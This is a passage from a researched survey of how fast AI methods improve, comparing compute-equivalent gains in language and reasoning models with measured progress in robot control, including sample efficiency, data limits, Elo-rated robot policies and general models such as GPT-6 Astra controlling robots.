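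The estimate rises to about 9 times a year (range 3 to 40) if it uses the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones. The most capable model of the year isn't always the most efficient, because a developer can train it by spending more on ordinary methods. Choosing models by b finds the best methods, but may also include models whose training compute was underestimated.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much efficiency varies between developers. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Their regression splits each score into contributions from training compute, release period, developer and factors specific to the model.

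A tenfold rise in compute added 0.789 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Moving from the first release period to the last added 0.692 at the same compute. Progress shared by all developers therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. This equals a factor of about 3.5 per year between the midpoints of the two periods.

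That yearly rate is uncertain. The same calculation gives 7.8 for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, so all of the shared gain had appeared by then. With only the ten major developers, the gain drops to about 2.2 and isn't clearly different from no gain.

The differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as the baseline group of small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. These advantages can come from better datasets or larger teacher models as well as better algorithms. Even after Mertens and colleagues controlled for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

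Compute mattered most at the frontier (the highest scores reached so far). The best score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. According to the regression, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than this, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the calculation relies on an outside website's estimate. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute mattered most.

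Better methods made a larger difference below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% on the exam, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

Because efficiency varies this much, the estimated rate depends heavily on which models a researcher follows. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), follows the models that reached each level with the least compute so far, and estimates progress of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Distillation can inflate this rate, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that the smaller one learned from.

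Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and made a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Ho says these numbers might differ on another day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b supports a lower rate. It scores much higher than GPT-3 on a general knowledge exam after the same amount of training compute, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. A steady rate of 10 would also imply a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs aren't very different. Ho thinks better data and methods that save more compute at larger scale could explain much of such a gain, and that progress may have sped up recently.

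| Estimate | Models released | What stays fixed | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score | about 3.5 | none given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | up to 2025 | Combined capability | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | up to 2025 | Combined capability | 9 | 3 to 40 |
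| Ho's best guess | recent | Capability, all training counted | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catching up | 2023–2025 | Combined test score | 16 to 60 | none given |

The ranges in the table mix statistical intervals, the spread of several calculations and personal judgement. They overlap widely, so the rates can't show that progress has sped up since 2023. The later estimates also include some gains from training after pretraining, which the 2012–2023 estimate leaves out.

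### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

After pretraining, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, and Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models used to answer.

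Loss doesn't measure these gains. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued for using it to track AI progress. In reply, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but also a lower index score, 137 against 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

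Older trends in text prediction may also be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. More compute and better methods both lower the loss, so the acceleration could come from either.

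In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models. They fitted a curve to the test scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1. They then divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably based on. The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. It ranged from 1 to 100 across several pairs of models and three tests in science and mathematics, with a central value of about 10. Ho and colleagues estimated a similar gain of 9.6 for the Transformer in their regression, though the later experiments with LSTMs suggest a much larger one at scale.

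Part of the gain comes from extra computation when the model answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer directly or reason at length first, so Ho and Berg compared both settings with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. The two effects multiply, so in a tenfold gain each would account for a factor of about 3.2.

Even that division gives training too much credit, because the newer model already wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor without long reasoning. Long reasoning multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has treated reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make such long answers useful, which improves results but raises the cost of every use.

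The estimate may also include improvements in Claude 3.7 Sonnet that are unrelated to reasoning. Ordinary methods improved too during the years the GPT curve covers, so the curve probably overstates what compute alone achieves and therefore understates the gain from reasoning.

A tenfold gain from one invention does not necessarily recur every year. If reasoning models give a tenfold gain in the year they arrive, and pretraining methods give a threefold gain every year, the total gain that year is 30-fold. The next year it falls back to threefold, unless reinforcement learning keeps improving.

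*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose pretrained versions had the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year. That is about half (95% interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open reasoning models improved. The gain could come from better reinforcement learning, more compute spent on reinforcement learning, or longer answers, so it can't be converted into a rate of algorithmic progress.

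The highest index score among models of all kinds has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models. Either the date is imprecise or something else had already sped progress up. The test for accelerations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a single date deserves little confidence.

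### Mathematics, software and other reasoning

Outside researchers can't yet calculate a yearly rate of progress in reasoning that accounts for all the compute involved, because developers publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining. The longest record, loss on Wikipedia, reflects knowledge of facts such as a footballer's birthplace as well as the ability to follow an argument. MMLU-Pro also tests a mix of knowledge and reasoning.

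Mathematics has the best separate evidence of any part of reasoning, and it seems to have improved faster than the averages. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult school competition problems, without any reasoning models, and found that shared progress was worth 11 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 times on the general exam. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six tests. On four of them, the best scores older models reached with a given amount of pretraining compute were still a good guide to the best scores of newer models. But in mathematics, the best score at a given amount of compute kept rising.

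One likely reason is that computers can check mathematical answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models improved on most of the tests they examined but showed essentially no gain on about a tenth. The models improved little at writing fiction, where quality is hard to check, or at identifying where a photograph was taken, which depends partly on perception. A rate of progress measured on competition mathematics would therefore be a poor guide to reasoning in general.

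Progress can differ even between tasks with checkable answers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a record score of 170 on its mathematics index. On its software engineering index, GPT-6 Astra scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

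## Measured progress in control

In control, experience is often scarcer than compute, and a count of operations then leaves out the scarcest input. A developer can improve a text predictor by buying more chips and training on existing text, but a robot arm that learns by practice has to make real attempts. At ten seconds each, a million attempts take 116 days without a pause, and a faster processor doesn't shorten that. The arm also wears out, breaks things and needs somebody to put the objects back.

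### Sample efficiency

Researchers can also measure progress by how much experience a system needs. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score on a task. A sample is one step of experience, in which the system observes its situation, acts and sees the result. If a new algorithm needs 10 million steps and the old one needed 40 million, the new one is four times as sample-efficient, however much compute either uses.

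Dorner collected published training curves, which plot score against experience, and read off how many samples each algorithm needed to reach a given score. Fitting an exponential to the best result at each date gave these doubling times:

| Task | What the system observes | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari video games | Screen images | 10 to 18 months |
| Moving simulated bodies | Exact positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months, average 11 |
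| Moving simulated bodies | Camera images | 4 to 9 months, average 5 |

The measured rate of progress depends on the target score. On Atari, efficiency doubled every 11 months when the target was the score of DQN, a 2015 system, but every 18 months when it was the score of a stronger system from 2017.

The fastest rate, from the camera tests, is the least reliable because those tests dated only from 2018. On one of them, making a simulated body walk, the trend implied that within six and a half years an algorithm would need only a single step of experience to reach the target score. Dorner pointed out that this is almost certainly impossible, so the trend could not continue.

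Some of the gain came from using compute in place of experience. Researchers made an existing Atari algorithm more than ten times as sample-efficient by retuning it, mostly so that it updated its network more often per frame. One version used 32 times as much compute per frame. This could be a step backwards if progress is measured by the number of operations, but it would be worthwhile for someone with one slow robot and plenty of chips.

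Fast simulation makes poor sample efficiency easy to overlook. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, equal to 39 days of play, and its training took 9.5 days. (Dorner gives 38.6 hours of play, but 200 million frames at 60 frames a second is 38.6 days.) In 2019 MuZero used 20 billion frames, equal to more than ten years of play, and finished training in 12 hours. Training was 19 times faster but used 100 times as much experience. A real machine can't practise faster than real time, so the same change would have increased its practice from 39 days to more than ten years.

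OpenAI's robot hand for turning a Rubik's Cube needed nearly 10,000 years of simulated experience, according to the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023). But its training used only 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, about 4% of what a leading AI model used at the time.

People need far less practice than neural networks to learn a game. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) compares a person with a hypothetical, infinitely large network on a slowed-down shooting game. The network would need 18 million steps to match the score a person reaches after a few rounds, or about 10,000 times as much practice. On the strategy game Dota 2, the gap is roughly 100- to 1,000-fold.

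Dorner's rates come from games and simulations. Tests on real robots existed, but so few researchers had published results on them that Dorner couldn't calculate a rate. The study also didn't measure how well skills transfer from simulation to a real machine, which matters as much as sample efficiency if simulated practice takes very few resources.

### Robot training compute and the overhang

Epoch AI has also estimated the training compute of 26 models that researchers had tested on real manipulation tasks, in which a robot handles objects. It fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest to date when they were released. In August 2025 this trend was at about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one hundredth of the trend for the largest AI models of any kind.

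Most of that compute was used for training unrelated to robots. Developers usually build a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, on top of a model already trained on pictures and text. Epoch AI counts all earlier training of any parameter that affects the robot's actions. Among ten models for which it reported robot-specific training separately, the largest amount was about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times below the frontier. But the count leaves out compute used to run simulations and generate artificial training data. One family of Nvidia models that produced such data included a model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

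Published trend lines show that from 2018 to 2025, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year for robot models and about 5-fold for frontier models, with robot models almost three years behind. But the largest robot models in the data, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, date from 2022, when Google connected its language model PaLM to a robot. The largest from 2025 used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 360 times less than xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI left out many robot models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their compute closely enough.

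Epoch AI thinks that robot developers can't yet make good use of more compute. Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that train much larger models for other purposes, so a lack of chips or money probably doesn't explain why the robot models are smaller. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of data is a key constraint and that robot hardware may be another. The evidence for the data shortage is indirect, coming from correspondence with roboticists and public talks.

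If this is right, robotics has a compute overhang, meaning that developers could afford more compute than they now use. With enough data, they could raise training compute 100-fold without waiting for better chips. That increase equals 6.6 doublings, or almost three years of normal growth, and would take only as long as reserving the machines. The overhang applies only to training, because a robot's on-board computer couldn't run a model 100 times as large.

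### Testing the data explanation

Newer experiments mostly support Epoch AI's view. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of people handling objects with hand-held grippers, which record each movement without the need for a robot. Xiaomi also trained models on 20,000 hours and on smaller shares of the same data, gave them all the same further training on robots, and tested them on four chores in unfamiliar rooms. The success rate was 26% without the gripper data, 53% with an eighth of it and 75% with all 20,000 hours.

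With an eighth or a quarter of the data, the model's error on new examples fell and then rose as training continued. Using more compute to repeat those hours of data would not have helped, because the amount of data was the limit.

Doubling the model from about 5 to 10 billion parameters also raised the success rate from 75% to 79%, while doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 points. Xiaomi limited the comparison to 20,000 hours because of its compute budget, so this developer, at least, was short of both compute and data.

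*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) likewise reports that success kept rising as real robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. First-person video of people at work can be recorded without a gripper, but its benefit is less consistent. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), increasing this video from 100 to 10,000 hours raised success on simulated tasks from 71.2% to 80.0%. In another set of runs, success stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% as the video increased from 100 to 50,000 hours.

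Developers can also get more out of each hour of practice. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let a robot model practise many tasks at once and found that it also improved at tasks it had never practised. The improvement grew with the number and variety of the practice tasks. A fleet of robots doing different jobs could therefore share the practice needed to learn them.

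### Forty-four robot policies on one scale

Robot tests, like language model tests, are useful for only a short time, so few tests have covered both old and new systems. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) puts 44 policies (programs that choose a robot's movements) released between December 2022 and October 2026 on a single scale. Most are vision-language-action models or similar networks that also predict how the scene will change, and three are general language models that control the robot through a fixed program.

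The scale is the Elo scale from chess, except that the policies play against tasks instead of each other. Every policy gets a rating R and every task a difficulty D, with

odds of success = 10^((R − D)/400)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A policy with the same rating as a task has odds of 1, so it succeeds half the time. A policy rated 400 points above the task has odds of 10, which is a 91% success rate. Each additional 120 points doubles the odds, which raises a 50% success rate to 67% but a 90% rate only to 95%.

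*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links benchmarks through the systems tested on several of them. Yang and colleagues linked four benchmarks in the same way, using 212 test cases and 395,092 trials. Of the 44 policies, 25 had been tested on at least two of the benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks gave partial credit for failed attempts, for instance for grasping a can without lifting it.

Developers often fine-tune a policy for one benchmark, so the full model also allows a policy's level on a particular test to differ from its general rating. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, succeeded in 97% of its trials on the LIBERO benchmark but almost never on the newer RoboDojo. Its level on LIBERO was 657 points higher, and it ranks only 38th overall.

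To check the scale, Yang and colleagues hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its other results. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 when they used the other policies' average. Results from tests with one robot arm and tests with two are less closely related. Results on LIBERO, which uses one arm, predicted results on the two-arm RoboTwin 2.0 less accurately than the other policies' average did.

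A straight line fitted to all 44 policies rises by 171 points a year, so the odds of success on a given task grow 2.7-fold a year. On this trend, if a policy succeeds at a task half the time, one released a year later succeeds 73% of the time. The table compares this average with the pace before and after June 2026, when the company Galaxea released its model G0.5.

| Policies | Elo points a year | 95% interval | Time for the odds to double |
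|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 | 171 | 116 to 238 | 8.5 months |
| All, before G0.5 | 107 | 39 to 178 | 13.5 months |
| All, from G0.5 onwards | 608 | 194 to 1,004 | 2.4 months |
| Record holders, up to G0.5 | 69 | 54 to 232 | 20.8 months |
| Record holders, from G0.5 onwards | 727 | 536 to 1,323 | 2.0 months |

The pace for the record holders rose about tenfold. But the later pace is estimated from eight records set within about four months, and the increase would be only 2.3-fold if the true values were at the ends of the two intervals closest to each other.

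The timing also raises a doubt, because seven of those eight record holders have results on RoboDojo, which came out in July 2026, and four have results on no other test. Yang and colleagues note that progress on a test can slow after its first months. For a policy with results on only one test, their model also attributes 82% of the policy's distance from the average to general ability, so some skill specific to RoboDojo could be counted as general progress.

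Adapting to RoboDojo can't easily explain all of the recent progress, however. On the version of RoboTwin 2.0 with randomised scenes, the best score stayed at 46% for more than a year after the benchmark's release in June 2025, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. Progress probably sped up in mid-2026, but four months is too short to show whether a pace of 730 points a year will last.

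### What the rating combines

The 171 points a year measure total progress, including the effects of more robot data, more compute, better methods and better language and vision models for developers to build policies on. Yang and colleagues didn't collect figures on the compute or data used for each policy, so their ratings can't show how much each factor contributed.

The 8.5-month doubling time for robots can't be compared with Ho and colleagues' 8 months for language models. The robot figure tracks the odds of success and includes gains from all sources, including hardware and spending, which the language-model figure excludes.

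In Xiaomi's experiment, eight times as much gripper data raised success from 53% to 75% without any new method. This multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, which equals 170 Elo points, or an average year of progress. The comparison is loose because Xiaomi averaged over four chores on real robots, while the Elo ratings come from simulated tests. Still, a field that increased its data eightfold every year might improve at this rate with no algorithmic progress.

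All four benchmarks are simulated and cover only manipulation, so they give no rate of progress for walking or driving. The ratings also depend heavily on how much the test scene varies. Randomising the scene on RoboTwin 2.0 made a typical task 424 points harder, enough to cut a 50% success rate to 8%. At the average pace, policies would need two and a half years to improve by that much.

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed robot demonstrations and deployments task by task and found that developers rarely show a robot coping with new objects or places without retraining. Robots also struggled with precise work. A Physical Intelligence robot could turn a key in a lock, but it took about five times as long as a person, and the company didn't show it opening any other lock. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on the set of challenges that included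 the key.

### The data cost of precision

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why small tolerances make tasks so much harder for a robot to learn by imitation. They trained more than 100 policies in simulation, on tasks such as pushing a square peg into a square hole, and varied the number of demonstrations and the clearance between peg and hole.

At each clearance, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent depended strongly on the clearance. With 10 mm of clearance, the exponent was −0.72, so halving the failure rate took 2.6 times as many demonstrations (2^(1/0.72)). With 4 mm, it was −0.19, and halving the failure rate took 38 times as many.

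They then calculated the number of demonstrations N needed for a fixed success rate at clearance P, and fitted

ln N = m/(P − c) + n

Here m and n are constants for a given task and success rate, and c is the smallest clearance the system can approach. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit. For the peg at 50% success, m is 8.59 and c is 2.35 mm. Reducing the clearance from 10 mm to 5 mm takes about 8 times as many demonstrations, and reducing it from 5 mm to 4 mm takes 7 times as many again. The sevenfold increase is uncertain, because the separate power laws at those two clearances imply only a doubling. Below 4 mm the formula is an extrapolation, and it gives a 3,000-fold increase from 4 mm to 3 mm.

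A yearly rate of progress in control therefore means little without a stated tolerance. A company that doubled its demonstrations every year, and changed nothing else, would take three years to tighten its tolerance from 10 mm to 5 mm.

In a task that involved rolling a ball into a target area, extra demonstrations had no predictable effect until Xu and colleagues enlarged the policy's network. A shortage of compute can therefore be mistaken for a shortage of data.

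Xu and colleagues could also change the limit c without collecting more demonstrations. The original demonstrator adjusted the peg's position twice at the mouth of the hole, and these hesitations were hard for the policy to learn from. Another demonstrator went straight in and missed about half the time at 5 mm. Training only on this demonstrator's successful attempts lowered c from 2.35 to 1.27 mm. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm. If the formula holds on real machines, which nobody has yet tested, no number of demonstrations would let the robot without that camera fit a peg with 3 mm to spare.

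## How gains in reasoning models carry over to robots

In 2026, researchers found that general models, trained mainly on text, images and code, could control robots. Improving a general model may therefore now improve robots, even without new discoveries in robotics. This makes it harder to defend measuring separate rates of progress for reasoning and control, which assumes that the two improve independently.

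A general model can contribute in three ways. It can be the base of a robot policy, processing the camera images and the instruction while a smaller network, trained on robot data, produces the movements. It can supervise a trained robot policy by approving or changing the movements that the policy proposes. Or it can control the robot directly, without a trained policy.

### As the base of a robot policy

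Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ScaleVLA* whether a stronger base model makes a better policy. They froze general vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, so that robot training couldn't change them, and attached the same kind of movement network to each. The table compares the smallest and largest base models on two sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. LIBERO-Goal tests whether a policy follows different instructions, and LIBERO-Long tests whether it can carry out several steps in a row.

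| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2 billion | Goal, 552 billion | Long, 2 billion | Long, 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

On Goal, the largest base model did better with 10 demonstrations than the smallest did with 50. On Long, the largest scored 75.0% with 10 demonstrations, below the smallest's 82.4% with 50. By interpolation between the rows, five demonstrations with the largest model worked about as well as 15 to 20 with the smallest, so the better model reduced the robot data needed by roughly three-quarters. The advantage shrank with more demonstrations. With 50 on Long, an 8-billion-parameter base model scored 87.2%, slightly more than the largest.

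On a real two-armed robot, the policy built on the largest base model plugged in a phone charger in 9 of 10 trials, and the one built on the smallest did so in 4 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur about 6% of the time. A third policy, built on a small base model already trained on large amounts of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10, so training on robot data helped nearly as much as using the larger model.

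These bases differ in more than size. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek and received 568 tokens per observation, while the others are ordinary networks from two other families and received 212. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, success stayed between 43% and 46% as the ordinary bases grew from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, then rose to 55% with the DeepSeek model. That improvement may be due as much to DeepSeek's training or the extra tokens as to size.

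The larger base model took 216 milliseconds to produce a batch of movements, compared with 115 for the smallest. The gap was small because the larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token and doesn't write out any reasoning. But it needed four data-centre chips instead of one.

An earlier experiment found a weaker link between general ability and robot skill. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same method to turn nine general models, with up to about 31 billion parameters, into robot policies. Pretraining was essential, since policies trained from scratch failed badly on two of the three benchmarks. But a model's scores on general questions about images predicted its robot performance on only one benchmark. On LIBERO-Long, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 55.8%, while a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 46.8%. Extra training on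 questions about robot scenes didn't improve robot performance, even when it made the models much better at answering those questions.

Vision was the weak point, since freezing the network's image-processing part cut success on one benchmark by 21 to 42 percentage points. Yu and colleagues froze that part in every base model, which may have hurt the small models more and exaggerated the benefit of a large one.

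### As a supervisor

In Anthropic's tests of July 2026, general models usually made a good robot policy worse when they supervised it. Berman and colleagues let language models accept, adjust or replace each movement proposed by MolmoAct, a trained policy, on 40 LIBERO tasks. MolmoAct did worse with every supervisor than it did alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall in the tests, was a worse supervisor than two older Claude models because it overrode good suggestions too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete on its own, the best supervisors sometimes succeeded.

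By autumn, supervision improved results on a harder benchmark, RoboDojo. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests that combined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a trained robot policy. Some set-ups also gave Astra notes and code it had prepared from demonstrations of the tasks.

| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens used by Astra (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
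| Astra sets goals, π0.5 chooses all movements | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra checks π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, with notes | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra checks π0.5's movements, with notes | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Checking the policy's movements helped, but setting goals for it didn't. A better supervisor only partly explains why the July and autumn results differ. MolmoAct was good at the familiar tasks, so a supervisor had little to correct, while π0.5 failed at more than nine in ten. The last two rows show that robot data still mattered, because adding a weak trained policy to the same general model with the same notes raised success by 24 points.

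### In direct control

Direct control improved most. In July, Berman and colleagues found that general models controlling a simulated arm completed 0 to 5.5% of LIBERO tasks, and no model could make a simulated humanoid stand up from the floor. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), another benchmark from that month, models had to control a simulated body to find an object and sit on it. The best model succeeded in 16.8% of episodes.

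OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra chose target positions for the robot's hands, and ordinary software planned the path to each target. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, while the best of the 40 public robot policies scored 19.3%. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because, unlike the public policies, it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

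Results varied widely between tasks. On open-ended tasks, such as picking up the object that an instruction describes, Astra succeeded 31% of the time and the best-ranked public policy 2%. On precision tasks, Astra scored 4% and that policy 17%. Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, while one trained policy did so in 59% of attempts. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October contest with a similar result. Four general models beat specialised policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four trailed a specialised policy at opening doors, pouring and other general manipulation.

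Tests on real robots also showed this split. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Yu and colleagues' charger policy, trained on demonstrations of its task, succeeded 9 times in 10. Zhang, Wang and colleagues stopped their real-robot tests after Astra's movements damaged equipment.

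Later models improved quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests by the company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) extended the tests to ten household and industrial tasks on a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. All the models walked to their goal easily in the navigation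 episodes, but they got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. None of them put any laundry into the washing machine.

### Why July and autumn differ

The change of model explains more of the improvement than the change of test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the older GPT-5.5, given the same controls and task descriptions as Astra, succeeded in 0.9% of attempts, about 1/25 of Astra's success rate.

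Results also depend on how the model connects to the robot. In July, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten LIBERO tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image and read off the object and distance at that point. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra scored 9.7% on RoboDojo when it set joint angles, 15.6% when it set hand positions and 18.1% when it gave directions and distances. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' 22.5% comes from the same model and benchmark with a different set-up.

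Extra steps made an even larger difference. With notes from demonstrations and ten times the usual step limit, Astra scored 81.9% on RoboDojo, because it could detect a failed grasp and try again. With these settings, an episode took more than three hours on average. A real robot can't always keep retrying, since some mistakes, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone, and repeated collisions wear out the machine.

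The humanoid results are also less of a reversal than they seem. In July, Berman and colleagues asked models to balance the humanoid or lift it off the floor without a pretrained controller, while playing a toy piano depends less on split-second balance. Berman and colleagues' direct-control tests and the RoboDojo step limit both excluded the model's thinking time, so the scores don't show that general models have become fast enough to make the 83 decisions a second that a legged robot needs.

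### Do general test scores predict robot skill?

If reasoning ability carried over to robots at a steady rate, ordinary test scores would predict robot skill. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tests for such a relationship, which it calls an observational scaling law. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, here means that a model revises its own notes and code between attempts while its parameters stay fixed. Six models practised each of 18 RoboDojo tasks for up to 17 rounds, and the paper compares their results with their scores on 17 public benchmarks.

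Spatial reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with performance on the first attempt, and perception scores had the same correlation with the level the models reached after practice. Coding scores had a correlation of at most 0.37 with any of the five measures of robot performance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on public coding tests but solved 1 of the 18 tasks, while Astra solved 15.

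With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. The chance of two unrelated rankings agreeing at least this closely is below 1%. But Li, Yu and colleagues, who call their analysis exploratory, compared four kinds of ability with five measures of performance. If those 20 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such match would be about 15%.

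A larger comparison finds a stronger link between coding and robot skill. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two across 21 language models in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Li, Yu and colleagues chose six recent models that were all good at coding, so coding skill probably varied too little to show a clear relationship.

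Even in Playground's data, the relationship between coding and robot skill did not hold for the newest leading models. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by 7 and the robot rating by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose by 20 and the robot rating by only 70 points. The robot rating therefore rose about 13 times as much per point of coding improvement for the GPT models as for the Gemini models. GPT-6 Astra had scored only 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the general intelligence index from Artificial Analysis (2026).

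### The case that robots need their own data

Before GPT-6 Astra came out, the writer ameliakmichael argued that robotics depends only weakly on frontier models. Robot policies use a general model mainly to understand the instruction and recognise objects. Small open models with 3 or 7 billion parameters already do this well enough, so a stronger one adds little. Robots lack data about movement and contact, and no equivalent of internet text exists to supply it. New frontier models had therefore made little visible difference to robots.

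The argument assumes that general models handle only the understanding, so it doesn't apply when a general model chooses the movements itself, as Astra did. ameliakmichael anticipated this possibility, and also suggested that frontier models might build more realistic simulations or infer robot actions from ordinary video. Either could let robotics advance without collecting much more real-world data, so trends based on today's data collection could underestimate future progress.

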